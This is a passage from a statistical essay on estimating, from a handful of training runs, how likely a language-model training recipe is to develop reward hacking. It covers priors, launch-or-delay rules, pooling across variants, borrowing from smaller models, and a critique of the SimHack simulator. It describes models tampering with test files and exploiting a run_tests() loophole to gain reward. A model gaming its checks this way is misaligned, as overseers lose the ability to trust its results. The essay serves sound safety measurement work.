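A cautious bound can also cause harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes a newborn who was the first to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, which gives the child about a 2% chance of having the disorder. A prior based on the available information and medical advice puts the rate at 1 in 14,000 and the chance at about 5%, so the cautious bound understated the child's risk by more than half.

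A prior based on the opinion that a new countermeasure will probably work should carry little weight in a safety claim by the countermeasure's designers. A prior based on records of earlier runs should carry more, because other people can check the records, and leaving them out makes the estimate worse.

### Launch or delay

A posterior leads to a decision once the developer states what each mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of launching a run that hacks, and D the cost of delaying a run that would have stayed clean. If θ is the predictive probability that the run hacks, launching has an expected cost of θ × L and delaying one of (1 − θ) × D. Launching is cheaper if

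θ < D / (D + L).

If a wrong launch is nine times as bad as a wrong delay, the threshold is 10%. After five clean runs, the uniform prior gives 14%, which means delay, while Jeffreys, the neutral prior and Beta(1, 9) all give less than 10%, which means launch. If a wrong launch is only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%, and every prior in the table with a defined answer means launch. At nineteen times, the threshold is 5%, and only the prior with even odds on p = 0 means launch. This ratio can matter as much as the prior. L is small if someone watches the run and stops it as soon as hacking spreads. It is much larger if nobody notices and the model is deployed, because hacking learned in training may carry over to harmful actions after deployment, as Deng and colleagues mention.

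The rule uses the posterior mean because the expected loss from one launch depends only on that mean. Replacing θ with the 45% upper bound would count caution twice, in both L and θ. The rule would then require a delay even if a wrong launch were only 1.5 times as bad as a wrong delay.

Drug developers often use another kind of rule, which Kerman describes for early trials. They continue with a drug if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds a set level is high enough. For training, the rule might be to launch if the posterior probability that p is below 30% is at least 90%. After five clean runs, that probability is 88% with a uniform prior and 95% with the Jeffreys prior, so the decision again depends on the prior. Drug companies also calculate how often such a rule would err at various true rates, and they tighten it if it would err too often. If p were exactly 30%, five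 clean runs would occur 17% of the time, so the rule with the Jeffreys prior would allow a launch that often.

### Checking how much depends on the prior

The simplest check is to report results under several priors side by side, as in the table. If they all lead to the same decision, the choice of prior doesn't affect it. With five runs, the number that hack can take only six values, so the analyst can also list the prediction for each value before training. Doing so shows a problem with Beta(1, 9). If all five runs hacked, it would still put the next run's chance of hacking at 40%, which few people would believe. A uniform prior would give 86%.

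A prior's summary values may not determine how strong it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends asking experts for the mean of p and a value they are 95% sure it won't exceed, then fitting a beta distribution. Kerman tried a similar method on a rare side effect and found two distributions that met both conditions, one equivalent to about 29 pseudo-patients and the other to about 157.

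When different priors lead to different decisions, the analyst can work out which belief would reverse the decision. With a 10% threshold and five clean runs, a uniform prior leads to a delay. A Beta(1, b) prior leads to a launch if b is above 4, which corresponds to an initial expectation that fewer than one run in five will hack. Assigning more than 7% prior probability to p = 0, and spreading the rest uniformly, also leads to a launch. Readers can then judge whether they hold either belief without agreeing on a complete prior.

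An assessor can also state only the beliefs they can defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that any particular family of priors is questionable for safety-critical systems with few or no recorded failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor divide the possible failure probabilities into ranges and give each range a probability. They then search all the priors consistent with those probabilities for the one that gives the worst prediction.

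Suppose a developer assumes only that there is an even chance that p is at most 10%. After five clean runs, the chance that the next run hacks could be anywhere from almost 0% to 14%, depending on the rest of the prior. The upper end comes from a prior with half its probability at exactly 10% and half at about 29%. If 14% is acceptable, the developer can launch without specifying the prior further. The worst prior depends on the question, though, so this one might not give a cautious upper limit on p, for example.

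Earlier recipes are the best source for an informative prior. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues' *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* uses the record of previous similar systems this way. Such information can improve an estimate more than a few new runs would. Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to runs of a smaller model, predicted typical onsets for new recipes more accurately than five real runs of each recipe did. Their runs would still be a poor basis for a prior about an ordinary recipe, because the team deliberately gave every environment a loophole that could be exploited for higher reward.

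Kerman advises against taking earlier data at face value, since conditions change between experiments. In his method, an earlier hack rate r counts as only m runs, fewer than the real number, and the prior becomes

Beta(⅓ + m × r, ⅓ + m × (1 − r)).

Suppose a similar recipe hacked in four of ten runs and the new recipe has had five clean runs. With a neutral prior and only the five clean runs, the estimated chance that the next run hacks is 6%. Including the ten earlier runs at full weight raises the estimate to 28%, and giving them the combined weight of three runs raises it to 18%. How much to discount the earlier runs depends on how much p varies between similar recipes, which can't be estimated from a single earlier recipe.

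## Pooling counts across variants of a recipe

Developers often train several variants of a recipe a few times each instead of repeating one recipe many times. The variants might differ in data order, learning rate or the size of a penalty. If the variants behave similarly, each one's runs are evidence about the others, so pooling the counts can improve the estimates. How much to pool depends on how much p differs between variants, which is hard to learn from a few runs of each.

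Suppose a developer trains five variants three times each, and the numbers of hacked runs are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

If the developer analyses each variant separately, the estimates of p are 0%, 0%, 33%, 0% and 67%, but the Clopper-Pearson intervals are too wide to be of much use. The interval runs from 0% to 71% for each variant estimated at 0%, and from 9% to 99% for the last variant.

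Complete pooling treats all 15 runs as if they came from one recipe. Three of the 15 hacked, so every variant gets an estimate of 20%, with an interval from 4% to 48%. The interval is narrower only because the developer has assumed that the variants are identical. In *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in code generation, seven of ten runs ended in hacking at one value of a setting called λ, and two of ten at another. Complete pooling would give 45% for both values, far from the observed rates of 70% and 20%.

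Partial pooling gives each variant its own estimate but pulls it towards the average, an effect called shrinkage. If all five variants share a Beta(1, 4) prior, which has a mean of 20%, the usual beta update gives the estimates in the last column.

| Hacked runs | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 20% | 37.5% |

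If the true probabilities follow a Beta(1, 4) distribution, partial pooling is the most accurate of the three. Its root-mean-square error is 13 percentage points, compared with 21 for no pooling and 16 for giving every variant the true average of 20%. These are averages over many variants, and shrinkage can still make the estimate for a particular variant worse.

### Two hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes both the runs within each variant and the differences between variants. The **beta-binomial model** is the simplest for counts. For variant j, with k(j) hacked runs out of n(j), it assumes

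k(j) ~ Binomial(n(j), p(j)),
p(j) ~ Beta(m × s, (1 − m) × s).

Here m is the average of p across variants, and s determines how similar the variants are. The standard deviation of p between variants is √(m(1 − m)/(s + 1)). For known m and s, the estimate for variant j is

(s × m + k(j)) / (s + n(j)).

Beta(1, 4) has m = 0.2, s = 5 and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The average counts as five runs and the variant's own data as three. The formula gives the unpooled estimates as s approaches zero and complete pooling as s grows without limit.

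**Logistic regression with a random intercept** describes the differences on the scale of log-odds:

k(j) ~ Binomial(n(j), p(j)),
log(p(j) / (1 − p(j))) = μ + u(j),
u(j) ~ Normal(0, τ²).

The parameter μ is the log-odds of hacking for a typical variant, u(j) is variant j's departure from it, and τ is the spread between variants. If p is 20% for a typical variant, then 95% of variants have a p between 9% and 40% when τ is 0.5, between 3% and 64% when τ is 1, and between 0.5% and 93% when τ is 2. The estimates have no simple formula, so the analyst needs software such as Stan to compute them. The model's advantage is that the analyst can add known differences between the variants, such as the learning rate, to its second line.

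A full Bayesian analysis also needs priors for μ and τ. A normal prior for μ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 is close to uniform on the probability scale. A much wider prior is less neutral than it may look, because with a standard deviation of 10 it puts about 65% of its weight on probabilities below 1% or above 99%.

### When the spread is unknown

The estimates of 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% treat m and s as known, but the developer estimated m as 20% from the same 15 runs and simply picked s = 5. The developer can account for uncertainty in both by giving each a prior. Suppose m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and s is equally likely to be 1, 5 or infinite.

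| s | Prior probability | Probability after 15 runs | Estimate for 0 of 3 | Estimate for 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very different variants) | 33% | 32% | 7% | 57% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Infinite (identical variants) | 33% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

Averaging over the three values of s gives estimates of 15%, 28% and 41% for variants with 0, 1 and 2 hacked runs. These are close to the earlier estimates but less certain. For the variant with two hacked runs, the 95% credible interval widens from 0.10–0.71 to roughly 0.09–0.89. For a variant with none, the upper end of the interval rises from 0.41 to about 0.47.

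The 15 runs hardly changed the probabilities of the three values of s. With three runs per variant, only four counts are possible, and they often differ between variants by chance alone. If all five variants had a p of 20%, there would be a 42% chance that at least one had two or more hacked runs. The problem is worse when hacking is rarer. If all 15 runs had been clean, every variant would have the same count, and the developer would learn almost nothing about how much the variants differ.

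The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior for the spread. If the developer assigns a prior probability of 80% to the variants being identical and splits the rest equally, the estimate for the last variant falls from 41% to 29%. If s = 1 gets the 80% instead, the estimate rises to 52%.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that data can never rule out a spread of zero. The likelihood stays above zero however small the spread becomes, so a prior that concentrates its weight on very small spreads will dominate the result. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior for the variance, which many analysts used because it seemed uninformative, has a sharp peak near zero, and changing the constant 0.001 can change the conclusions.

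Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation unless there are fewer than about five groups, because with so few the prior leaves too much probability on very large values. In his example, a study of coaching for a US school test, the uniform prior worked well for all eight schools, but with only three it allowed implausibly large differences between schools. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly, removed most of that tail. The half-Cauchy is one of the half-t priors, which *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) compared with inverse-gamma priors in simulations. The half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, though with longer intervals.

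Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine a few studies of a rare side effect. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (Günhan, Röver and Friede, 2018) uses a half-normal prior for τ with scale 0.5 and median 0.34. It applies this prior to three studies of children with liver transplants, in which three of 210 patients developed a particular complication. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, estimated τ as 0.00, while the Bayesian estimate was 0.33, almost exactly the prior median. There were too few events to estimate the spread between studies, so the 0.00 is not evidence that the studies agreed, and the 0.33 came mostly from the prior.

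The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 is probably too narrow for training recipes. In Günhan and colleagues' model, τ is the standard deviation of a treatment's effect between trials, and they call a τ of 1 large. The two settings in *hacktrace* differ by 2.2 in log-odds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6. The prior gives a τ above 1.6 a probability of less than 1%. The true difference may be smaller, because ten runs per setting give a noisy estimate, but a scale of 1 or 1.5 seems a better starting point. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a narrower and a wider prior.

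### Why continuity corrections fail

Meta-analysis is the usual way to combine results from separate studies, and its standard methods look suitable for variants of a recipe. They calculate the log-odds for each variant and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. But the log-odds of zero hacked runs out of three is minus infinity. The usual fix, called a continuity correction, adds a small number c to both the hacked and the clean count of any variant without events. Its log-odds and variance are then

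y = log(c / (n + c)), v = 1/c + 1/(n + c).

The weight of each variant is 1/v. For the five variants in the example, the pooled estimate depends heavily on c.

| Treatment of the clean variants | Pooled estimate of p |
|---|---|
| c = 0.5, the usual choice | 28% |
| c = 0.1 | 35% |
| c = 0.01 | 47% |
| Leave them out | 50% |

All of these estimates are above the plain average of 20%. Adding less imaginary data (a smaller c) makes the estimate worse because it gives the clean variants a very large variance. They then lose nearly all their weight, and the average depends mostly on the two variants that hacked.

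The same calculation also hides the differences between variants. Standard methods compare variants using Cochran's Q, a weighted sum of their squared deviations from the average, which should be about 4 for five identical variants. Here Q is between 1.6 and 3.5 for all three corrections, which is below 4, so the usual formula sets the estimated spread between variants to zero.

The medical review *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C* pooled ten groups of children, seven of which had no cases of lasting heart weakness. Its main analysis used a logistic model with a random intercept, and it tried corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 only as a check. A conventional heterogeneity statistic was 0%, but the researchers did not take this as evidence that the groups were alike. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains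 analytic consistency* shows that including or excluding trials without events can change the clinical conclusion, so omitting such groups is not a solution either.

Both hierarchical models above avoid the correction because they use the binomial probability of each count directly, and that probability is well defined even when the count is zero.

### Which variants belong together

Partial pooling assumes that the variants are exchangeable. Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, define quantities as exchangeable if permuting their labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Variants of a training recipe are exchangeable if swapping their names before the runs began wouldn't change the developer's predictions. Exchangeable variants can have very different values of p, as long as the developer can't say in advance which will be high.

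Randomly shuffled data orders are exchangeable. Some may lead to far more hacking than others, but the developer has no reason to expect more from order 3 than from order 5. They are not exchangeable if the developer chose some of them to delay hacking.

**A different learning rate.** Suppose three variants use learning rates of 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.0001. Even a developer who doesn't know whether a higher rate encourages hacking should expect the first two variants to behave more like each other than like the third. Swapping the labels would change that expectation, so the variants are not exchangeable. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could markedly change how hacking developed. Including the learning rate in the regression helps because the model then has to treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

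A variant that removes the loophole doesn't belong in the same pool as variants that keep it. Suppose one of the three clean variants in the example closes the loophole by running the tests on a separate machine. Pooling gives that variant an estimate of 12.5%, which is probably too high, and makes the other variants look safer than they are. Without that variant, three of 12 runs hacked, so the average rises from 20% to 25%. Replacing one loophole with another raises a similar problem. In the health-question runs of Wang and colleagues, the onsets under two judge biases were almost 400 steps apart.

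If the developer knows that variants fall into groups, such as those with and without a monitor, each group can have its own average. Zhou and Ji call this partial exchangeability. The groups should be based on what the developer knew before training, because grouping variants by their counts would make each group look more uniform than it is.

### How shrinkage can hide a dangerous variant

A developer looking for a dangerous variant cares most about the extreme result, which shrinkage changes most. In the example, the last variant's estimate falls from 67% to 37.5%. The chance that its p is above one half is 69% with no pooling and a uniform prior, 23% with the shared Beta(1, 4) prior, and about 32% with an unknown spread. Even if all three of its runs had hacked, the Beta(1, 4) estimate would be only 50%, so a rule to discard any variant with an estimate above 50% could never discard one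 after three runs.

Cancer researchers have studied this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several cancers that share a mutation. Each cancer is a "basket", often with few patients. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) simulated five baskets in which the drug worked for either 15% of patients, counted as ineffective, or 45%. In one scenario, it was effective only in the smallest basket, which had seven patients. A hierarchical model that pooled all five baskets detected the effect in 63.7% of simulations, compared with about 69 to 70% for the other methods, including analyzing each basket separately. If baskets are recipe variants and responses to the drug are hacked runs, the pooled model was the most likely to miss the one variant with a high rate of hacking.

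Pooling also caused false alarms. Daniells and colleagues set each method's threshold to give a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a basket effective when the drug worked in none of them. With 13 patients per basket and one effective basket, the hierarchical model's error rate for the other baskets rose to about 17%. With two to four effective baskets, it ranged from 22% to 42%. The equivalent mistake with training runs would be to reject a safe variant because most of the others hacked.

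Researchers disagree about whether the data can show when to pool. Freidlin and Korn compared hierarchical models with simple pooling in simulations and concluded that the outcomes seem to contain too little information to decide (abstract reproduced by cancer.fr, 2013). They suggest simple pooling when there is a strong reason to expect similar results. Zhou and Ji still recommend careful borrowing. They argue that someone who chooses a prior that borrows across groups believes the groups are probably similar, and should therefore care more about how the method performs when they are. That argument suits a search for promising drugs better than a safety check, where missing one exception can matter more than the precision gained on the other variants.

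### Ways to limit the damage

*Covariates.* If the developer can name a reason why a variant might differ, the logistic model can include it:

log(p(j) / (1 − p(j))) = μ + β × x(j) + u(j).

Here x(j) could be the share of problems that the starting model already solves, since Wong and colleagues saw less hacking on easier problems. The model then pulls each variant's estimate towards the prediction for its own x(j) instead of the overall average. But five variants are barely enough to estimate one slope, and Gelman notes that adding predictors increases the number of groups needed.

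The normal distribution makes very unusual variants nearly impossible, so the model shrinks their estimates strongly toward the mean. Zhou and Ji suggest a t-distribution for u(j), whose heavier tails allow occasional outliers and shrink them less. This helps most when a variant has enough runs to stand out clearly. Two hacked runs out of three are not very unusual for an ordinary variant, so heavier tails alone would change the example little.

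*Mixtures.* The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model (EXNEX), which Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed, lets each variant either share the common distribution or have a separate prior. A simplified version shows how it works. Give each variant an even chance of following the shared Beta(1, 4) or its own uniform prior. Two hacked runs out of three have a probability of 11% under the shared prior and 25% under the uniform one, so the chance that the last variant stands apart rises from 50% to 69%. Its estimate is then

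0.31 × 37.5% + 0.69 × 60% = 53%.

The estimate for a clean variant rises only from 12.5% to 15%, so the mixture makes the suspicious variant much more visible with little effect on the others. In simulations by Daniells and colleagues with one effective basket, EXNEX had an error rate of about 12%, compared with 17% for full pooling. EXNEX did worse when several baskets were effective, partly because a few patients can only slightly change the initial 50% probabilities.

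An analyst can also average over several ways of grouping the variants, weighting each by how well it explains the counts. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (Kane, Chen and Kaizer, 2019) presents software that does this by considering whether each pair of groups is exchangeable. Five variants make ten pairs, each exchangeable or not, which gives 1,024 combinations. For a much smaller version, suppose there is an even chance that all five variants share one p or that exactly one differs, with each equally likely to be the exception. With uniform priors for the probabilities, the counts raise the chance that the last variant is the exception from 10% to 34%. That justifies more runs, but not treating the variant as different.

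The simplest check is to repeat the analysis leaving out one variant at a time. Without the last variant, only one of 12 runs hacked, and the average falls from 20% to 8%. Without the third, the average is 17%, and without any one of the clean variants, it is 25%. So more than half of the average that pulls down the last variant's estimate comes from that variant itself.

The developer can also check whether the other four variants would have predicted the last variant's result. If all five share one p with a uniform prior, one hacked run in 12 gives a 7% chance of two or more in the next three. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because the developer picked the most extreme of five variants after seeing the counts. A few more runs of the last variant would test the difference better than a more elaborate model. Until then, the developer should report each variant's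 raw count beside its pooled estimate, so that readers see the 2 of 3 as well as the 37.5%.

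## Borrowing evidence from smaller models

Developers can often run a small model many times but the large model they care about only a few times. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, a run of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 13 hours on an A100 chip, compared with 49 hours for the four-billion-parameter version. Runs of the small model are not exchangeable with runs of the large one, because the developer knows beforehand which model each run uses and may expect the two to behave differently. How much the developer can learn about the large model from the small runs depends on how p changes with model size.

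### How p might change with size

If the developer knows only whether hacking becomes more or less common as models get larger, small runs can bound the large model's p on one side only. Suppose larger models hack at least as often as smaller ones. If seven of ten small runs hack, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the large model's p is at least 39%, but ten small runs without hacking would put no upper limit on it. If larger models instead hack at most as often, small runs give only an upper limit, which would be 26% after ten runs without hacking.

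Published experiments disagree about whether larger models hack more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained coding models of several sizes with the same exploitable tests. The final hack rate was 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with seven billion and 65% with 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The reward checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The share of hacked answers fell from 42.6% with two billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion. Both papers report shares of answers rather than of runs, so neither measures how p changes with model size.

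In *Countdown-Code*, a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that check its solution. Only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was their only extra training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of them, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) compared Llama models with one and three billion parameters under three prompts. Hacking took off at steps 41, 51 and 64 in the smaller model. In the larger model, it took off at steps 53 and 66 under two of the prompts, and not within 100 steps under the third. The company concludes that the larger model hacks more slowly, but the paper reports only one onset for each model and prompt, so luck could explain much of the difference.

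The pattern sometimes carries over from smaller models to larger ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak grader. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the share that a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate in all three models.

Which training recipe leads to less hacking can also depend on model size. Under a more extreme reward, Yao and colleagues found that an algorithm called DAPO led to far more hacking than GRPO at two billion parameters, but slightly less at eight billion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a group of fine-tuning methods suppressed reward hacking in 58% of cases for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For models with 70 billion, the methods suppressed it in no cases, and hacking increased on average. A developer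 who uses small models to choose the safest recipe could therefore choose the wrong one for a larger model.

### Counting a borrowed run as a fraction of a run

When the size of the difference is unknown, the developer can use the small runs at a discount. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, does this by raising the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power w between 0 and 1. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, describe it in a tutorial on borrowing from earlier clinical data. For training runs, it becomes

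prior(p | small runs) ∝ likelihood(p | small runs)^w × initial prior(p).

With an initial Beta(a, b) prior and k₀ hacked runs among n₀ small ones, the result is

Beta(a + w × k₀, b + w × (n₀ − k₀)).

Each small run therefore counts as a fraction w of a run, and all n₀ together count as w × n₀ runs. The large runs then update this prior at full weight. Kerman's method, which discounts the runs from an earlier recipe so that together they count as m runs, is the same calculation with w = m/n₀.

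Suppose none of ten small runs and none of three large runs hacked. With a uniform initial prior and w = 0.3, the ten small runs count as three clean large runs. The posterior is Beta(1, 7), which gives the next large run a 12.5% chance of hacking. The chance would be 20% without borrowing and about 7% at full weight.

The table shows the same prediction for other results from the three large runs.

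| Weight of the ten clean small runs | 0 of 3 large runs hacked | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| Learned from the data | 11% | 27% | 76% |

If evidence from smaller models gets full weight, the predicted chance of hacking is only 27%, even when every large run so far has hacked. With a weight of 0.3, the prediction is still only 50%.

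The power prior reduces the influence of the small runs but does not correct for bias in a known direction. If larger models tend to hack more, small runs without hacking bias the estimate downwards at any weight above zero. In that case, it is better to model the log-odds of hacking in the large model as those in the small model plus a shift, with a prior that favours positive shifts. Estimating the shift requires separate evidence, such as results from earlier recipes trained at both sizes.

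### Who sets the weight

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of the power prior is that the weight given to the old data is hard to choose. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains that, for a given weight, the power prior is in one mathematical sense the best compromise between ignoring the old data and pooling them fully, but this doesn't determine what the weight should be.

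The weight w should also depend on the number of small runs, n₀. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* gives two reasons for discounting old data: the sources may differ, and a large old dataset may outweigh a small new one. At w = 0.3, ten small runs count as three, but 100 would count as 30 and far outweigh three large runs. More small runs improve the estimate of the small model's p without making the two models any more alike. It is therefore easier to decide how many large runs the small ones are worth in total, then divide by n₀ to get w.

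A developer of a new countermeasure who sets the weight after seeing clean small runs can choose one that makes the large run look safe. To prevent this, someone else could set the weight, or the developer could fix it before training either model. Either way, the results should be reported under several weights. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does this for trials with too few children, using the earlier data at full weight, at half weight and not at all. In the example with no hacked runs, a developer who launches only when the risk is below 10% would launch at full weight and delay at a weight of 0.3. The decision then depends on how similar the two models are, which can't be determined from the ten small runs alone.

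### Learning the weight from conflict

Analysts can also treat the weight w as unknown and estimate it partly from the large runs. The normalized power prior gives w its own prior distribution and rescales the prior for p at each value of w so that the area under it is one. Without this rescaling, as Chen and colleagues explain, the borrowed data would already influence the prior on w.

The last row of the table uses a simple version in which w starts out equally likely to be 0, 0.3 or 1. For each weight, the analyst calculates the probability of the large runs' result, then updates the three probabilities by Bayes' theorem. If all three large runs hack, the probability of w = 0 rises from 33% to 89%, so the small runs have little influence on the estimate. If one hacks, the probabilities become 35%, 40% and 25%, close to where they started. Three large runs are therefore enough to detect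 a severe conflict with the small runs, but not a moderate one.

An alternative is to use the single weight that makes the large runs' result most probable. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* attributes this empirical Bayes approach to Gravestock and colleagues. Here it would give the small runs full weight if all three large runs were clean, a weight of 0.14 if one hacked, and no weight if all three did. Full weight is hard to justify after only three clean runs, since the screening countermeasure also had three clean runs before it failed.

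Larger samples would not solve the problem completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) studies binomial data with a beta prior on the weight. As both samples grow, the learned weight goes to zero if the sources conflict, but it does not converge to one if they agree. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove a similar result for a wider class of models, where any discrepancy between the sources eventually drives the weight to zero. They propose choosing the prior on the weight to encourage borrowing when the sources agree and limit it when they conflict, but with only three large runs, that prior largely determines the answer.

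Borrowing may not make a test more sensitive. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites Cuffe's warning that borrowing in clinical trials may add no power, and can reduce it, if the analyst keeps the false-positive rate under control even when the old and new data conflict.

### How SimHack uses small runs

The power prior borrows only the final count from the small runs. SimHack, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, borrows how hacking spreads during those runs and combines it with measurements of the large model at the start of its training.

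In the main environment, the researchers estimated each prompt's starting probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers by sampling 1,024 answers before training. SimHack converts them into two log-ratios,

Z = [log(correct/other), log(hacking/other)],

and represents the effect of training as an offset Δ, which starts at zero. If the starting model hacks a prompt in 0.1% of answers and gives a wrong but honest answer in all the others, the second log-ratio is −6.9. An offset of 6.9 would raise hacking to 50%. For a hack ten times rarer, the required offset is 9.2, only a third more. Prime Intellect saw something similar with a one-billion-parameter model that earned hidden reward for using a particular word. The word "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of answers before training, but in 47.7% by step 100.

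A simulated step then proceeds as follows:

1. The recipe selects the prompts, and the program draws a random set of answers to each from the current probabilities.
2. It compares each answer's reward with the others for the same prompt, much as GRPO does.
3. It combines the correct and hacking answers, weighted by these relative rewards, into a short summary of the batch. Each prompt has fitted numbers that describe how strongly its answers affect other prompts and how strongly it responds to them.
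4. From this summary it computes a multiplier A and an addition b for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

The offset changes according to

g(t) = A(t) × Δ(t) + b(t),
M(t+1) = β₁ × M(t) + (1 − β₁) × g(t),
Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + ρ(t) × M(t+1).

M is a running average that smooths the updates, β₁ is a fitted constant, and ρ follows the recipe's learning rate. To fit the model, the researchers feed it the actual batches from the small runs and adjust its parameters to maximize the log-likelihood of the observed mix of answers.

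For a new recipe, the program starts from the large model's own probabilities and uses the new prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate. A thousand simulated runs would give a smooth distribution of onset times, but they would still be based on the same few real runs.

### The dataset and the main test

Of the 325 runs in the dataset, 205 used the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 120 used the four-billion one. The run_tests() loophole accounts for 305 runs under 31 settings, which vary the selection and order of prompts, the number of rollouts, the learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The other 20 runs, ten per model, use the Lazy environment. The dataset took about 9,000 A100 hours.

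For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the large model 100 times each, only one of which matched the small model's recipe. They also had ten real runs of each large-model recipe, which they repeatedly split at random into two groups of five. They used one group as the result to predict and the median onset of the other (at a hack rate of 50%) as a rival prediction.

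| Large-model recipe | SimHack's error | Error from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2, as in the small runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
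| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by median onset better than the five-run predictions did. Its rank correlation with the real runs was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five-run predictions.

The ten small runs took about 133 hours, less than three runs of the large model would take. Five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take almost 2,000 hours. But SimHack also needed about a million answers from the large starting model, roughly as many as 20 average training runs of that model would produce at 256 rollouts a step. Generating these answers requires no training updates, and the developer can reuse them for every recipe with the same starting model.

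### How much the comparison proves

The baseline's 23.5% error comes mainly from the noise in five runs, and the way the researchers split the runs makes it look larger. When ten runs are split into two groups of five, the two medians always fall on opposite sides of the median of all ten, or equal it. If one is 20 steps above the ten-run median and the other is 20 steps below, using one group's median to predict the other's gives an error of 40 steps, while using the ten-run median would give an error of only 20.

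The ten-run median would have exactly half the baseline's average error in steps, which suggests a relative error of about 12%. SimHack therefore predicted roughly as well as someone who already knew the median of all ten runs. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean a simulation beats any number of real runs.

In the recipe with zero error, almost certainly no more than two of the ten runs crossed the threshold before the last step. Runs that never crossed have the last step recorded as their onset. If three runs had crossed earlier, at different steps, all three would have landed in the same group in about one split in six, and the two groups' medians would have differed in those splits. The error was zero over 100 splits. It was also zero for the 20th percentile of onset, which suggests that no runs crossed early. This recipe's learning rate was less than half that of the others,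 so it would not be surprising if its runs hacked late or not at all.

SimHack correctly predicted that most runs of this recipe would reach the last step without crossing. But its error would have been zero whether it predicted hacking one step after the horizon or never. Without this recipe, SimHack still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for five real runs. If both methods always ranked the recipe latest, removing it also lowers the rank correlations to about 0.78 for SimHack and 0.50 for the five real runs. For the other recipes, recording uncrossed runs at the last step changes the median only if at least half of the runs failed to cross. Survival analysis can use uncrossed runs without assigning them an onset.

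SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at predicting early onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding how long it is safe to train. For the 20th percentile of onset, the researchers used a loss that penalizes predicting too late four times as heavily as predicting too early. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs, and it did worse on three of the seven recipes with a nonzero error.

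The number of recipes is also small. SimHack had the lower median error on six of those seven. If the two methods were equally good and the recipes independent, there would be a 12.5% chance of one of them having the lower median error on at least six. The recipes are not fully independent, because all eight predictions came from the same ten small runs.

The test also did not score predictions of p. The share of simulated runs that cross by step T estimates p(T), but checking that estimate would require many recipes in which some runs hack and others don't.

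### What would break the transfer

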